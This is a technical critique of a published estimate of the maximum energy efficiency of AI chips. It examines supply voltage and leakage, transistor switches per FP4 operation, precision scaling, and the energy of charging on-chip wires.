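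They compare this with the power used for switching. At 10^14 operations per second, a chip with an efficiency of 10^16 FLOP/J would use 0.01 watts, far more than the leakage. (The H100's real FP16 rate is about ten times higher, which would strengthen their case.)

The conclusion is sound at today's voltages. In the early 2000s, the industry forecast that leakage would overtake switching by the end of that decade, but it did not. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 paper that found leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

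At 0.1 volts the argument fails because it assumes the chip still does 10^14 operations per second. A transistor that leaks 0.2 picoamperes when off can carry only 46 times as much, about 9 picoamperes, when on at that voltage. With the 64-attofarad gate capacitance that Mamaluy and colleagues found, a signal would take 34 microseconds to pass through the 25 gates in the example. The clock could run at no more than 29 kHz, about 60,000 times slower than the H100's, so the chip would leak very little power but fall far short of 10^14 operations per second.

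Lowering the threshold voltage would make the chip faster. But when the supply is below the threshold, this raises the on-current and the off-current by the same factor, so the transistors leak more for a shorter time and the leakage energy per operation stays the same. Zhai and colleagues confirmed in circuit simulations that the best supply voltage does not depend on the threshold. FinFETs do help, because their gates control the channel better and bring the swing closer to the ideal, but the swing still cannot fall below 60 millivolts.

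Ho and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that leakage is negligible only if supply voltages stay high enough, and they list leakage at low voltage for further work. In the example above, 0.3 volts is high enough, but at 0.2 volts and 1% activity, leakage uses more than twice as much energy as switching.

### Comparing the estimates

Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 inverters in a 180-nanometre process and found that it used the least energy at 0.2 volts. Ho and colleagues cite a 2005 follow-up paper that found a similar result for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. The inverter chain's best voltage is this low, despite its 90-millivolt swing, because every gate switches in every cycle. Most logic switches less often, and more complex gates leak more. Zhai and colleagues calculate that a chain of two-input NAND gates behaves like an inverter chain nearly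 twice as long, which raises its best voltage.

*Limits of Parallelism and Boosting in Dim Silicon* (Pinckney, Dreslinski and colleagues, 2013) puts the energy minimum at about 0.3 volts for a 32-nanometre process with 15% activity, with a saving of nearly a factor of six. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 0.3 to 0.5 volts for practical circuits, with savings of a factor of 3 to 10.

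Measurements on a real chip also show a minimum in energy per instruction. *Energy Efficient Electronics System Challenges & Opportunities* (Borkar, 2016) reports results for an experimental Intel processor that can run at any voltage from 0.28 to 1.2 volts. It was most efficient at 0.45 volts, where it completed 4.7 times as many instructions per joule as at 1.2 volts. If energy depended only on CV², the gain would have been a factor of 7. At 0.28 volts, nearly all of the gain had disappeared. A more specialised 65-nanometre chip for video processing improved its efficiency by a factor of 9.6 at 0.32 volts.

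The highest estimate is a practical minimum of 0.5 volts, which Ho and colleagues cite from Datta, Chakraborty and Radosavljevic (2022). Of this, 0.2 volts keeps leakage acceptably low and another 0.3 volts provides enough current for the circuit to be fast. The 0.2 volts is close to the other leakage limits, so most of the difference comes from requiring speed, which a limit on energy efficiency does not strictly have to include.

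Leaving out leakage introduces little error in the middle of Ho and colleagues' range. The midpoint between 0.1 and 0.6 volts on a logarithmic scale is 0.245 volts. In the example above, the minimum energy including leakage equals that of a leak-free circuit at 0.29 volts for 1% activity and 0.22 volts for 10%, and the midpoint lies between these two voltages.

The lower end of the range, 0.1 volts, is too optimistic for ordinary logic. A leak-free circuit at that voltage would use five to eight times less energy than the best circuits in the example. Raising the lower end to 0.2 volts would move the midpoint to 0.35 volts and double the wire energy there. If Datta and colleagues are right that a useful chip needs 0.5 volts, its wires would use about four times as much energy as at the original midpoint.

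### What a lower voltage costs

AI chips today use far more than even 0.3 volts, mainly because circuits are slow at low voltage. The Intel processor slowed from 915 MHz at 1.2 volts to 60 MHz at its most efficient voltage.

*Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (Maras, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) simulates the trade-off in a 2-nanometre process for an AI circuit made up of a grid of 1,024 units that multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the products.

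| Supply voltage | Nominal clock speed | Clock speed allowing for variation | Gain in operations per joule | Gain expected from V² alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | 2.1 GHz | about 2 GHz | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 V | 1.3 GHz | 1.0 GHz | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 V | 0.6 GHz | 0.4 GHz | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The gains are smaller than V² predicts partly because the on-chip memory has to stay at 0.7 volts to work reliably.

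The third column allows for variation between transistors. No two have the same threshold voltage, and when the supply voltage is near the threshold, a small difference has a large effect on speed. All the units share one clock, so a single slow unit can hold back the whole grid. If the clock runs too fast, additions do not finish in time and the highest bits of the result are wrong. When Maras and colleagues put such errors into an image-recognition network, its accuracy fell to zero. Using 4-bit numbers did not make the errors rarer, because the circuit still added the products in a 24-bit register.

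Retraining networks to keep their sums small and ignoring the unreliable high bits recovered some of the lost speed. With these changes, running at 0.5 volts used an average of 39% less energy than running at 0.7 volts, with less than 1% loss of accuracy on image tasks.

The other remedy for slow circuits is to use more of them in parallel. Pinckney and colleagues found that spreading ordinary scientific programs over more processor cores reduced the best saving from a factor of nearly six to about four, because some steps cannot run in parallel and the cores have to exchange data. AI suits this approach better because matrix arithmetic is easy to split up. *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies* puts the possible gain for parallel work at about a factor of eight without loss of system performance. King Liu notes that parallelism stops helping once every core runs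 at its minimum-energy voltage, after which more throughput always requires more power.

Extra silicon is also expensive. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If its energy use and speed changed with voltage as the simulated grid's do, running at 0.5 volts would save $1,000 of electricity but require a second $30,000 chip to do the same work. The gap would be smaller at manufacturing cost, since the selling price includes a large markup.

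### Circuits that could run near 0.1 volts

Some circuits can save energy by running at 0.1 volts, despite leakage. In King Liu's model, energy keeps falling with voltage unless Lf/2α is greater than about 40, where L is the logic depth, f the fan-out and α the activity. Above that value, there is a voltage that minimizes energy. Zhai and colleagues derive the same condition for their inverter chains. With a fan-out of 4, staying below 40 requires a logic depth of less than 10 at 50% activity, or less than 2 at 10% activity. When Lf/2α is 40, a circuit uses 26 times less energy at 0.1 volts than at 0.7 volts.

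*Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* proposes AI chips of this kind. They would divide the arithmetic into very short stages, separated by registers that store intermediate results, so that few transistors sit idle. In the simulations, the energy of an adder with sufficiently short stages fell steadily as the voltage decreased.

Variation had seemed to make such chips impossible, because many gates at these voltages fail to push signals back towards their ideal values. The paper shows that a failed gate does limited damage, since it only weakens the signal a little and a healthy gate further on can restore it. A wrong result requires a cluster of k neighbouring gates to fail together. The probability of a circuit failing is roughly

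P(circuit) ≈ ½ × N × P(gate)^k

where N is the number of gates. At 3.25 times the thermal voltage, or 84 millivolts, k is about 8. If one gate in 100 fails, the probability per gate of a circuit failure is then around 10^-16. The same formula describes simulations of two kinds of adder and two kinds of multiplier. It implies that a circuit with more than 100,000 transistors could work at 80 to 130 millivolts.

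The expected saving is a factor of 10 to 100 relative to operation at 1 volt, but a chip at 0.7 volts already uses half as much energy as one at 1 volt. The simulations also assume an ideal swing. Nobody has built such a chip, and it would still need to correct errors caused by thermal noise and uneven delays. One suggested error-correcting code turns a 12-bit number into 19 bits. Short pipeline stages also need more registers, and registers and clock wiring already use about 35% of the power in the grid that Maras and colleagues simulated. The 0.1-volt end of Ho and colleagues' range is therefore possible only if this approach works.

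### Cooling the chip

The subthreshold swing is proportional to absolute temperature, so a colder chip can run at a lower voltage. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the ideal swing is 15 millivolts. Cooling to this temperature lowers the best voltages in the earlier example from 0.26 and 0.19 volts to 0.07 and 0.05 volts, and reduces the energy per operation by a factor of 15.

Refrigeration uses up much of this gain. A perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 77 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, which reduces the overall saving to a factor of four. A refrigerator with a fifth of the ideal efficiency would cancel the saving. Even the ideal saving is possible only because these circuits use much more energy than the minimum set by thermal noise. At that minimum, cooling saves nothing overall.

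Frank and Edwards suggest cooling adiabatic circuits to about 4 kelvin to reduce leakage. Reducing leakage would bring little benefit in conventional circuits at 0.7 volts, where it is already small.

Cooling also makes variation between transistors more harmful. A 10-millivolt difference in threshold voltage changes the current below threshold by a factor of 1.5 at room temperature and 4.5 at 77 kelvin, if the difference stays the same as the chip cools. To benefit from the lower voltage, manufacturers would have to match transistors about four times as closely as they do now.

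## How many transistors must switch for one operation

Ho and colleagues assume that a four-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. They base this range on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. They use the same range for the number of wires charged, reasoning that each switch charges at least one wire. An error in the switch count therefore changes the estimated maximum efficiency by the same factor.

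### A 4-bit multiplier

The circuit forms the 16 one-bit products of the schoolbook method, then adds them up column by column:

- Sixteen AND gates form the products, since an AND gate's output equals its two input bits multiplied together.
- Eight full adders and four half adders sum the columns. A full adder takes three bits from a column and outputs their sum as a two-bit number, whose upper bit carries over to the next column. A half adder does the same with two bits.

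Ho and colleagues assume that an AND gate or an XOR gate (which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ) takes 6 transistors and an OR gate takes 4. A half adder consists of one XOR and one AND gate, and a full adder consists of two XORs, two ANDs and one OR.

| Part | Number | Transistors each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Full adder | 8 | 28 | 224 |
| Half adder | 4 | 12 | 48 |
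| Whole multiplier | | | 368 |

They reduce the total to 300, since designers can usually save some transistors by optimising a circuit as a whole. An activity factor of 10% means that 30 of these switch, which is the lower end of the range. For the upper end, they assume that low activity saves little and that control logic and other overhead multiply the total by ten, to 3,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 300.

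The transistor count is realistic. Wee, Choi and colleagues used chip-design software to convert a 4-bit integer multiplier into 75 basic gates (*Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference*, 2026). At 4 to 6 transistors per gate, that is 300 to 450 transistors.

The activity factor of 10% is harder to defend. It is a typical average for a whole chip, where most of the logic is idle in any one cycle. A multiplier in a busy matrix unit receives new numbers every cycle, and each bit of a random number has a 50% chance of differing from the same bit of the previous number. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and colleagues, 2022) simulated arithmetic units with random inputs and counted how often their signals flipped. Half of the multiplier's eight input bits flipped per operation, along with about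 eight signals inside it. If half of the 300 transistors switch, a multiplication takes 150 switches instead of 30. The many zeros in real data lower this number, but some signals flip more than once before they settle, which raises it.

### Multiplying and adding in FP4

The multiplier handles integers, whereas the ceiling is for floating-point operations. The usual FP4 format has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so the significand (the mantissa plus an implied leading 1) is two bits long. Multiplying two significands takes four AND gates and two half adders, or 48 transistors. Adding the exponents takes about 40 more, and working out the sign takes 6. The total is about 94 transistors, about a quarter of the number in the integer circuit.

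Some of that saving is lost when the chip adds products together, because it must first shift each one according to its exponent. A chip could avoid the shift by doubling every FP4 value, which makes them all whole numbers between −12 and 12. The absolute value of each number fits in four bits, so the integer multiplier and one gate for the sign can multiply them. Ho and colleagues' circuit is therefore a reasonable substitute for an FP4 multiplier.

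A bigger problem is that half the operations in a matrix multiplication are additions, which use much wider numbers. A sum of thousands of products would lose accuracy if the chip rounded it to a few bits at every step. According to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, keep the running total of FP4 products in FP32.

A floating-point adder is complicated because it has to compare exponents, shift one number to line it up with the other, add them, find the leading 1 in the result and shift again. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) gives formulas for the number of gates in each step. For 8-bit inputs and an FP32 total, the shifters account for roughly half of the gates and the multiplier for only about a sixth.

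The table compares multipliers and adders in published designs. The energy figures are for an old 45-nanometre process and come from *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally. The gate counts for mixed 4-bit formats come from *Accurate Neural Training with 4-bit Matrix Multiplications at Standard Formats* (2021).

| Inputs and running total | Multiplier | Adder | Adder's share |
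|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integers, 8-bit total (Wee and colleagues) | 75 gates | 44 gates | 37% |
| 4-bit integers, 32-bit total (Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues) | 12 signal flips | 24 signal flips | 67% |
| 4-bit integer times FP4, FP16 total (*Accurate Neural Training*) | 264 gates | 731 gates | 73% |
| 4-bit integer times FP4, FP32 total (*Accurate Neural Training*) | 264 gates | 2,453 gates | 90% |
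| FP16, FP16 total (Dally) | 1.1 pJ | 0.4 pJ | 27% |
| FP16, FP32 total (Dally) | 1.1 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 45% |

At 4 bits, the adder uses more energy than the multiplier unless the running total is very narrow, while at 16 bits the multiplier uses more. *LLM-FP4* (2023) reports that the multiplier takes up the most chip area in integer units and the adder takes up the most in floating-point units. It also reports that a 4-bit integer multiplier is twice as large as an FP4 one.

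Estimates of how much extra hardware floating point needs overall vary with the adder. *Integer or Floating Point?* (2023) found that 8-bit integer and FP8 units with 16-bit totals take up almost the same area. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) counted gates instead and found that FP8 needs 53% more gates than 8-bit integers with a 16-bit total, and 183% more with an FP32 total.

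Keeping the total in 12 bits instead of FP32 reduces the gates in a unit with 8-bit inputs by about 60%, according to the formulas in *Towards Cheaper Inference*. Switching an existing image-recognition network to 12-bit totals reduced its accuracy from 76% to at most 69%, but retraining recovered the loss.

### A count for a complete operation

Matrix units can also share the complex FP32 adder among several products. They first add a group of products with simple fixed-point adders, then add the group's sum to the FP32 total in one step. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a unit in which 16 products share one FP32 adder. This group size matches the block size of NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, in which every 16 numbers share a scale factor.

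This arrangement allows a rough count for a complete FP4 multiply-accumulate. A product of two FP4 numbers fits in nine bits including the sign, and adding 16 such products takes 146 full adders, or about nine per product. If each gate in the FP32 adder has four transistors, the count is:

| Part | Transistors per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|
| 4-bit multiplier | 370 |
| Adding the products of a group | 250 |
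| One sixteenth of an FP32 adder | 610 |
| Total | about 1,230 |

This is about 615 transistors per FLOP. If half of them switch, that is about 300, the midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range. The midpoint is therefore a fair estimate for an arithmetic unit without registers, control logic or on-chip memory.

The lower end of 30 is harder to reach. A leaner design with the 94-transistor FP4 multiplier and a shared FP16 adder could use about 260 transistors per FLOP, not counting the circuitry that shifts the products. If half of them switch, that is 130 switches per FLOP. Data with many zeros might reduce this to around 100. Replacing 30 with 100 would raise the midpoint of the range from 300 to about 550, a factor of 1.8.

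Scale factors add almost no circuitry. *M2XFP* (2026) found that NVFP4 units take up only 2.3% more area than units for a similar format with larger blocks. Using integers would matter somewhat more. In Chen and colleagues' model, 4-bit integers with the same block scaling use 38% less energy than NVFP4. FP4 is usually more accurate, but integers can beat it if the software first transforms the data to spread out unusually large values.

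### The overhead on a real chip

Ho and colleagues estimate overhead from the H100, which completes about 541,000 FP16 operations per clock cycle at its peak dense rate. The chip has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 per operation. The researchers guess that at least a third of the chip serves FP16 arithmetic, which is about 49,000 transistors per operation. By the square rule, a 16-bit multiplier needs 16 times as many transistors as a 4-bit one, or 4,800. The H100 therefore uses about ten times as many transistors for each FP16 operation as a bare multiplier has.

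A closer count gives a similar answer. FP16 has an 11-bit significand, and an 11-bit version of the multiplier needs about 3,600 transistors. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so it has 99,000 transistors available, including those for an adder. The overhead would be a factor of seven if every product had its own FP32 adder of about 10,000 transistors, and about 20 if 16 products shared one. All of these figures depend on the guess of one third.

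The remaining transistors belong to caches, registers, instruction logic and arithmetic units for other formats. Even choosing which numbers to multiply takes a lot of circuitry. Suppose a unit reads three 4-bit numbers, two to multiply and one to add, from a set of eight registers. For each number, every bit of every register passes through an AND gate that either blocks it or lets it through. That takes 96 AND gates, six times as many as the multiplier has.

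Transistor counts exaggerate the energy overhead, however, because much of this circuitry rarely switches. Dally estimates that fetching an instruction, decoding it and fetching its inputs takes about 30 pJ in a 45-nanometre process, regardless of how much arithmetic the instruction does.

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead relative to the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% |
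| Four-element FP16 dot product | 6 pJ | 500% |
| FP16 matrix instruction | 110 pJ | 27% |
| 8-bit integer matrix instruction | 160 pJ | 19% |

(Dally's slides print 22% and 16% for the matrix instructions, apparently because they give the overhead as a share of total energy in those two rows.)

An instruction that performs a single multiply-add uses 21 times the energy of the arithmetic alone, because it carries 30 pJ of overhead. A matrix instruction spreads the same overhead over dozens of multiply-adds, so instruction overhead cannot justify a factor of ten in a chip built for matrix arithmetic. Registers, buffers and the clock still add to the total.

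A test chip described by Dally gives a rough upper limit for all of these together. It was built in a 5-nanometre process, does 1,024 4-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle and reaches 95.6 trillion operations per joule at 0.46 volts, or 10.5 fJ per operation. With the gate capacitance of 64 attofarads that Mamaluy and colleagues simulated, one switch at this voltage uses 13.5 aJ, so an operation uses as much energy as about 770 switches. Half of the values in the input matrices were zero, and dense data might take up to twice as much energy. But the total also includes the energy used by wires, which Ho and colleagues count separately. This chip therefore probably needs fewer than 1,500 transistor switches per operation, which makes 3,000 a cautious upper end for specialised hardware.

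### How energy grows with the number of bits

The FP16 ceiling of 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule depends on the square rule, which works well for integer multipliers. For floating-point numbers, the width of the significand matters more than the total width. The significand has 2 bits in FP4, 3 or 4 in the two FP8 formats and 11 in FP16. An FP16 multiplication therefore needs 121 one-bit products, about 30 times the 4 needed in FP4.

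The energy of an integer adder, by contrast, is roughly proportional to its width. Dally gives 0.03 pJ for 8 bits, 0.05 pJ for 16 and 0.1 pJ for 32. If the running total is always FP32, the final adder does not shrink when the inputs get narrower.

The next table compares the rule with published results. The FP8 and FP16 gate counts come from *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024), and the figures for signal flips follow from formulas by Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues.

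| Change in precision | What the source compares | Increase | Square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit to 8-bit integer | Gates, multiplier only (Wee and colleagues) | 5.2 | 4 |
| 4-bit to 8-bit integer | Gates, with accumulator (Wee and colleagues) | 4.1 | 4 |
| 8-bit to 32-bit integer | Energy, multiplier only (Dally) | 15.5 | 16 |
| FP16 to FP32 | Energy, multiplier only (Dally) | 3.4 | 4 |
| FP8 to FP16 | Gates, multiplier only (*Addition is All You Need*) | 1.8 | 4 |
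| FP4 to FP8 | Modelled energy, complete unit (Chen and colleagues) | 1.8 | 4 |
| 4-bit to 8-bit integer | Signal flips, 32-bit total (Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues) | 2.0 | 4 |
| 4-bit to 16-bit integer | Signal flips, 32-bit total (Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues) | 5.3 | 16 |

The rule holds for integer multipliers and for units whose running total narrows with the inputs. When the running total stays wide, halving the precision saves only about a factor of two. Chen and colleagues' comparison is inexact because their FP4 and FP8 formats use different block sizes and scale factors, but the signal flips show the same pattern.

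The FP16 ceiling depends strongly on the choice of rule. If going from FP4 to FP16 multiplies energy by 5.3 instead of 16, the ceiling rises to 8.8 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, and the gap to the H100 grows from a factor of 207 to about 630.

This calculation assumes that the FP4 ceiling is correct. The additions that keep the ratio down also make an FP4 operation use more energy than a 4-bit multiplication alone. An estimate that included the adder and had a higher switch count would lower the FP4 ceiling, which would offset part of the increase at FP16. The conversion to FP16 adds an uncertainty of about a factor of three to the uncertainty in the FP4 value.

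### Fewer bits, logarithms and zeros

Because the ceiling is stated per operation, operations that use less energy can raise it without better transistors. Whether they also provide more useful computation per joule depends on how much accuracy they lose.

Under the square rule, 2-bit operations would use a quarter of the energy of 4-bit ones, which would raise the ceiling to 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule. The formulas of Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues suggest a much smaller gain. With a 32-bit total, going from 4 to 2 bits reduces the signal flips per multiply-accumulate only from 36 to 24.

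Much of the remaining activity comes from negative numbers. In the usual binary representation, a negative number fills all the unused upper bits of the total with 1s, so a change of sign flips many bits. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues avoid this by adding the positive and negative contributions separately and subtracting once at the end. This reduces the flips from 36 to 24 at 4 bits and from 24 to 10 at 2 bits. With both changes, 2-bit arithmetic would use 2.4 times less energy than 4-bit arithmetic.

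Accuracy is a more serious obstacle. Wee and colleagues describe 4 bits as the practical operating point for language models because accuracy collapses at lower precision. Networks tolerate very short weights better than very short activations (the numbers that pass between layers), but shortening only the weights may save little. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found in simulations that activity inside the multiplier depended only on the wider input. Wee and colleagues found a larger benefit in circuit size, with a multiplier for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations needing 154 gates, compared with 391 when both have 8 bits.

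A chip that stores numbers as logarithms can multiply them by adding the logarithms, which takes less energy than ordinary multiplication. Rounding errors are also smaller for a given number of bits. Dally gives a maximum error of 9% for a 4-bit logarithmic format and 33% for 4-bit integers. Addition is harder because the chip must first convert the logarithms back into ordinary numbers. Dally suggests doing the most energy-intensive part of the conversion once per sum instead of once per product.

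A simpler version rounds only the weights to powers of two, so multiplying by a weight just shifts the other number. In Wee and colleagues' designs, this cuts the 4-bit multiplier from 75 gates to 18. The complete unit shrinks by only about half, from 119 gates to 60, because the accumulator stays the same. They also cite an earlier 5-nanometre design with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, in which the shift-based unit used 58% less energy than a conventional one.

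The coarse rounding reduced the average score of the language model Llama-3-8B on nine tests from 65% to 59%. Spacing the weights by factors of √2 instead of 2 raised the score to 64%, but the complete unit then needed 91 gates, only 24% fewer than the conventional one.

Eliminating the multiplier saves even less when the total is kept in a wide floating-point format. *Accurate Neural Training* replaces a 264-gate multiplier with a 49-gate circuit, shrinking the whole unit by about 8% with an FP32 total and 22% with an FP16 total. For 4-bit arithmetic, making addition more efficient would raise the maximum energy efficiency more than improving multiplication would.

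Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that detects zeros can skip those operations. The H100's sparsity feature does this for weights, and Dally lists sparser weights and sparse activations as future directions. Skipping does not reduce the energy of each remaining operation, so it raises the number of operations per joule only if the skipped ones are counted. With that counting, a network with 90% zeros could exceed a ceiling calculated for dense arithmetic by up to a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their ceiling with the H100's dense rate.

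## The energy of charging wires

Every signal that a transistor sends also has to charge a wire. In the model of Ho and colleagues, charging the wires takes about as much energy as switching the transistors. They calculate the wire energy per operation as C_L × L × N × V², where C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the supply voltage. Their ranges for these factors imply that wires alone would limit efficiency to between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule, which differs from the range they print. The calculation covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit.

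### Why wires came to rival transistors

Shrinking a wire and its surroundings in proportion does not change its capacitance per unit length. A thinner wire has less surface to hold charge, but the neighbouring conductors are closer, and the two effects cancel. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (Miller, 2016) compares a coaxial cable 1 centimetre thick with chip wires whose centres are 80 nanometres apart. The cable has a capacitance of about 1.5 picofarads per centimetre (pF/cm) and the chip wires about 2 pF/cm, although the cable is some 100,000 times larger.

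A transistor's capacitance, by contrast, falls as the transistor shrinks. Shalf (2025), in *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*, says this difference is why moving data is starting to use more energy than computing with it. At 2 pF/cm, a wire 0.32 micrometres long has the same capacitance as the 64-attofarad transistor gate that Mamaluy and colleagues simulated. Miller cites an estimate that a wire about three transistor widths long uses as much energy as the transistor driving it, and nearly all signals travel at least that far.

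The energy of sending a bit over a given distance fell while supply voltages were falling, but it barely changes now that voltages have nearly levelled off. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) projects that the energy per switching event will fall by only about 11% per chip generation up to 2034, because capacitance and voltage are both improving slowly.

### Measurements on real processors

The usual evidence that wires are important is *Interconnect-Power Dissipation in a Microprocessor* (Magen, Kolodny and colleagues, 2004), a study of one Intel processor. The chip had 77 million transistors and was made in a 130-nanometre process. Pangrle, an engineer at the design-software company Mentor Graphics, identifies it as the Pentium M, a laptop processor.

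Magen and colleagues took the capacitance of every connection from the chip's layout and simulated how often each one switched in 32 demanding tests. The simulated power was within 5% of measurements on the real chip. Wires accounted for just over half of the dynamic power, transistor gates for 34%, and the transistors' other terminals for the rest. The analysis left out the large second-level cache, which used very little dynamic power.

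Wires inside a functional block (local) and wires between blocks (global) each used about a quarter of the dynamic power. There were far more local connections, but wires made up only 25 to 40% of their capacitance, compared with about 80% for global connections. Clock connections were about 1% of all connections, but together with the transistors attached to them, they used around 40% of the power.

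More recent figures are scarce and do not measure the same thing. *Measuring and Modeling On-chip Interconnect Power on Real Hardware* reports that, in tests on a 28-nanometre AMD GPU, moving data across the chip used up to 14% of dynamic power in some applications. This is much lower than Magen and colleagues' result, but it excludes the short wires between neighbouring gates. The closest equivalent in the older study is the global connections that carry data, which used 21% of dynamic power. If wires made up 80% of the capacitance of those connections, the wires alone used about 17% of dynamic power, close to the GPU's 14%.

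Pangrle also describes a projection for a 22-nanometre processor core, in which wires and the clock still take a large share of the power. None of these sources gives the total share of power that wires use in a current AI chip. One half is a reasonable working figure, but it comes from a laptop processor more than 20 years old.

### Capacitance per metre

Ho and colleagues give C_L a range of 0.2 to 2 pF/cm. The upper end is today's value, which stayed the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. The 2022 roadmap projects no reduction over the following 15 years. For the lower end, they optimistically assume a tenfold improvement.

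Changing the insulator between the wires can reduce their capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant. This constant is about 4 for silicon dioxide and 1 for a vacuum, and Ho and colleagues conclude that better insulators could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four. According to ITRS's *Interconnect* (2007), part of the roadmap that preceded the IRDS, insulators with constants of 2.7 to 3.0 came into wide use with the 90-nanometre generation. That leaves a possible further reduction of about a factor of three.

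Progress since then has been slow because a material's dielectric constant depends partly on its density. Making the insulator porous lowers the constant but weakens the material, which has to survive polishing and etching during manufacture. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Interconnect Metals Need New Dielectrics* describes a long struggle to find materials that combine a low constant with mechanical and chemical stability. Air gaps between wires have a constant close to the ideal value of 1, and Intel used them in some layers of its 14-nanometre process, but a chip also needs solid material to hold its wires in place.

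The other way is to move the wires further apart. Magen and colleagues calculated that wider spacing could reduce a wire's capacitance by up to 40%, mostly from the first small increase in spacing. Combined with a perfect insulator, this would reduce capacitance by a factor of about five. Spacing out the whole circuit would be self-defeating, because the wires would get longer in proportion to the spacing while their capacitance per metre fell only slowly. Wires also can't be too close together, because the insulator eventually breaks down under the voltage between them. The IRDS expects this to slow the move to lower dielectric constants.

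The formula for a coaxial wire, one surrounded by a tube-shaped conductor, shows how demanding a tenfold improvement would be:

C_L = 2πε₀κ / ln(b/a)

Here ε₀ is a physical constant, κ is the insulator's dielectric constant, b is the inner diameter of the tube, and a is the diameter of the wire. With κ at 2.7, today's 2 pF/cm corresponds to a tube about twice as wide as the wire. Reaching 0.2 pF/cm would take a tube 16 times as wide as the wire with a vacuum inside, or 1,800 times as wide with today's insulator.

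The midpoint of the range, 0.63 pF/cm, is already ambitious. It is roughly the capacitance wires would have at their present spacing if air replaced all the solid insulation. If the largest possible reduction is a factor of five, the lower end should be 0.4 pF/cm and the midpoint 0.9.

### Wire length per transistor

For L, Ho and colleagues assume that the average wire is five times as long as the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. They multiply this by two estimates of how small transistors could become:

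- The upper end is 5 × 38 = 190 nanometres, since the IRDS expects the gate pitch to fall from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.
- The lower end is 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 nanometres. It starts from a gate 0.5 nanometres wide, the size of one repeating unit of a silicon crystal, and assumes that a transistor is five times as wide as its gate.

The factor of five comes from the H100's power consumption. If a share α of the transistors switches in each clock cycle and each of them charges one wire, the energy per cycle should equal the chip's power divided by its clock frequency. Ho and colleagues write this as

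α × C_L × L × N × V = 700 W / 1.83 GHz

where N is now the number of transistors on the chip. With C_L at 2 pF/cm and V at 1 volt, they get L = 24 nanometres / α. An activity factor of 10% then gives 240 nanometres, or five times the 48-nanometre pitch. As a check, they divide the H100's area by its number of transistors, which gives an average spacing of about 100 nanometres.

The paper gives N as 8 × 10^11, ten times the H100's 80 billion transistors. This is a misprint, because the result of 24 nanometres follows from the correct number. The equation also uses V where it should use V². This makes no difference at 1 volt, but at a more realistic 0.7 volts the correct formula doubles L to 490 nanometres.

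A larger problem is that the equation assigns all 700 watts to short wires, when the chip also uses power for long wires, memory and switching transistors. If half the power goes to wires, as in the Pentium M, L falls back to 240 nanometres, so this error and the voltage error roughly cancel. If only the quarter used by local wires counts, L is about 120 nanometres. The result is also inversely proportional to the activity factor, which is assumed, not measured.

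The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials said in a 2024 announcement that advanced logic chips contain more than 60 miles of copper wiring for tens of billions of transistors. With 80 billion transistors, that would be 1.2 micrometres of wire per transistor, five times the 240 nanometres above. But if the H100 had that much wire and charged a tenth of it in every cycle, its wires alone would use 1,700 watts, so much of the wiring must carry power or switch less often. For signal wires in today's chips, 240 nanometres per transistor is a reasonable estimate, uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction.

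The lower end of the range for L is much less realistic. A wire 12.5 nanometres long would span just 25 repeating units of the silicon crystal. The calculation also uses the width of a transistor as the gate pitch, which leaves no space between transistors. Ho and colleagues cite other estimates that put the smallest possible gate at about 3 nanometres. By the same method, this would give a minimum L of 75 nanometres and raise the midpoint from 49 to 119 nanometres.

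### The range that the inputs imply

Ho and colleagues set N equal to the number of transistor switches, which is 30 to 3,000 per operation. This is consistent with their L, because they divide the H100's wiring among its transistors and not its gates. N would otherwise look like an overcount, since a logic gate with four or more transistors usually has only one output wire. The supply voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

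| | Least energy | Midpoint | Most energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per length, C_L | 0.2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 49 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.245 V | 0.6 V |
| Energy per operation | 0.075 aJ | 55 aJ | 41 fJ |
| Operations per joule | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^13 |

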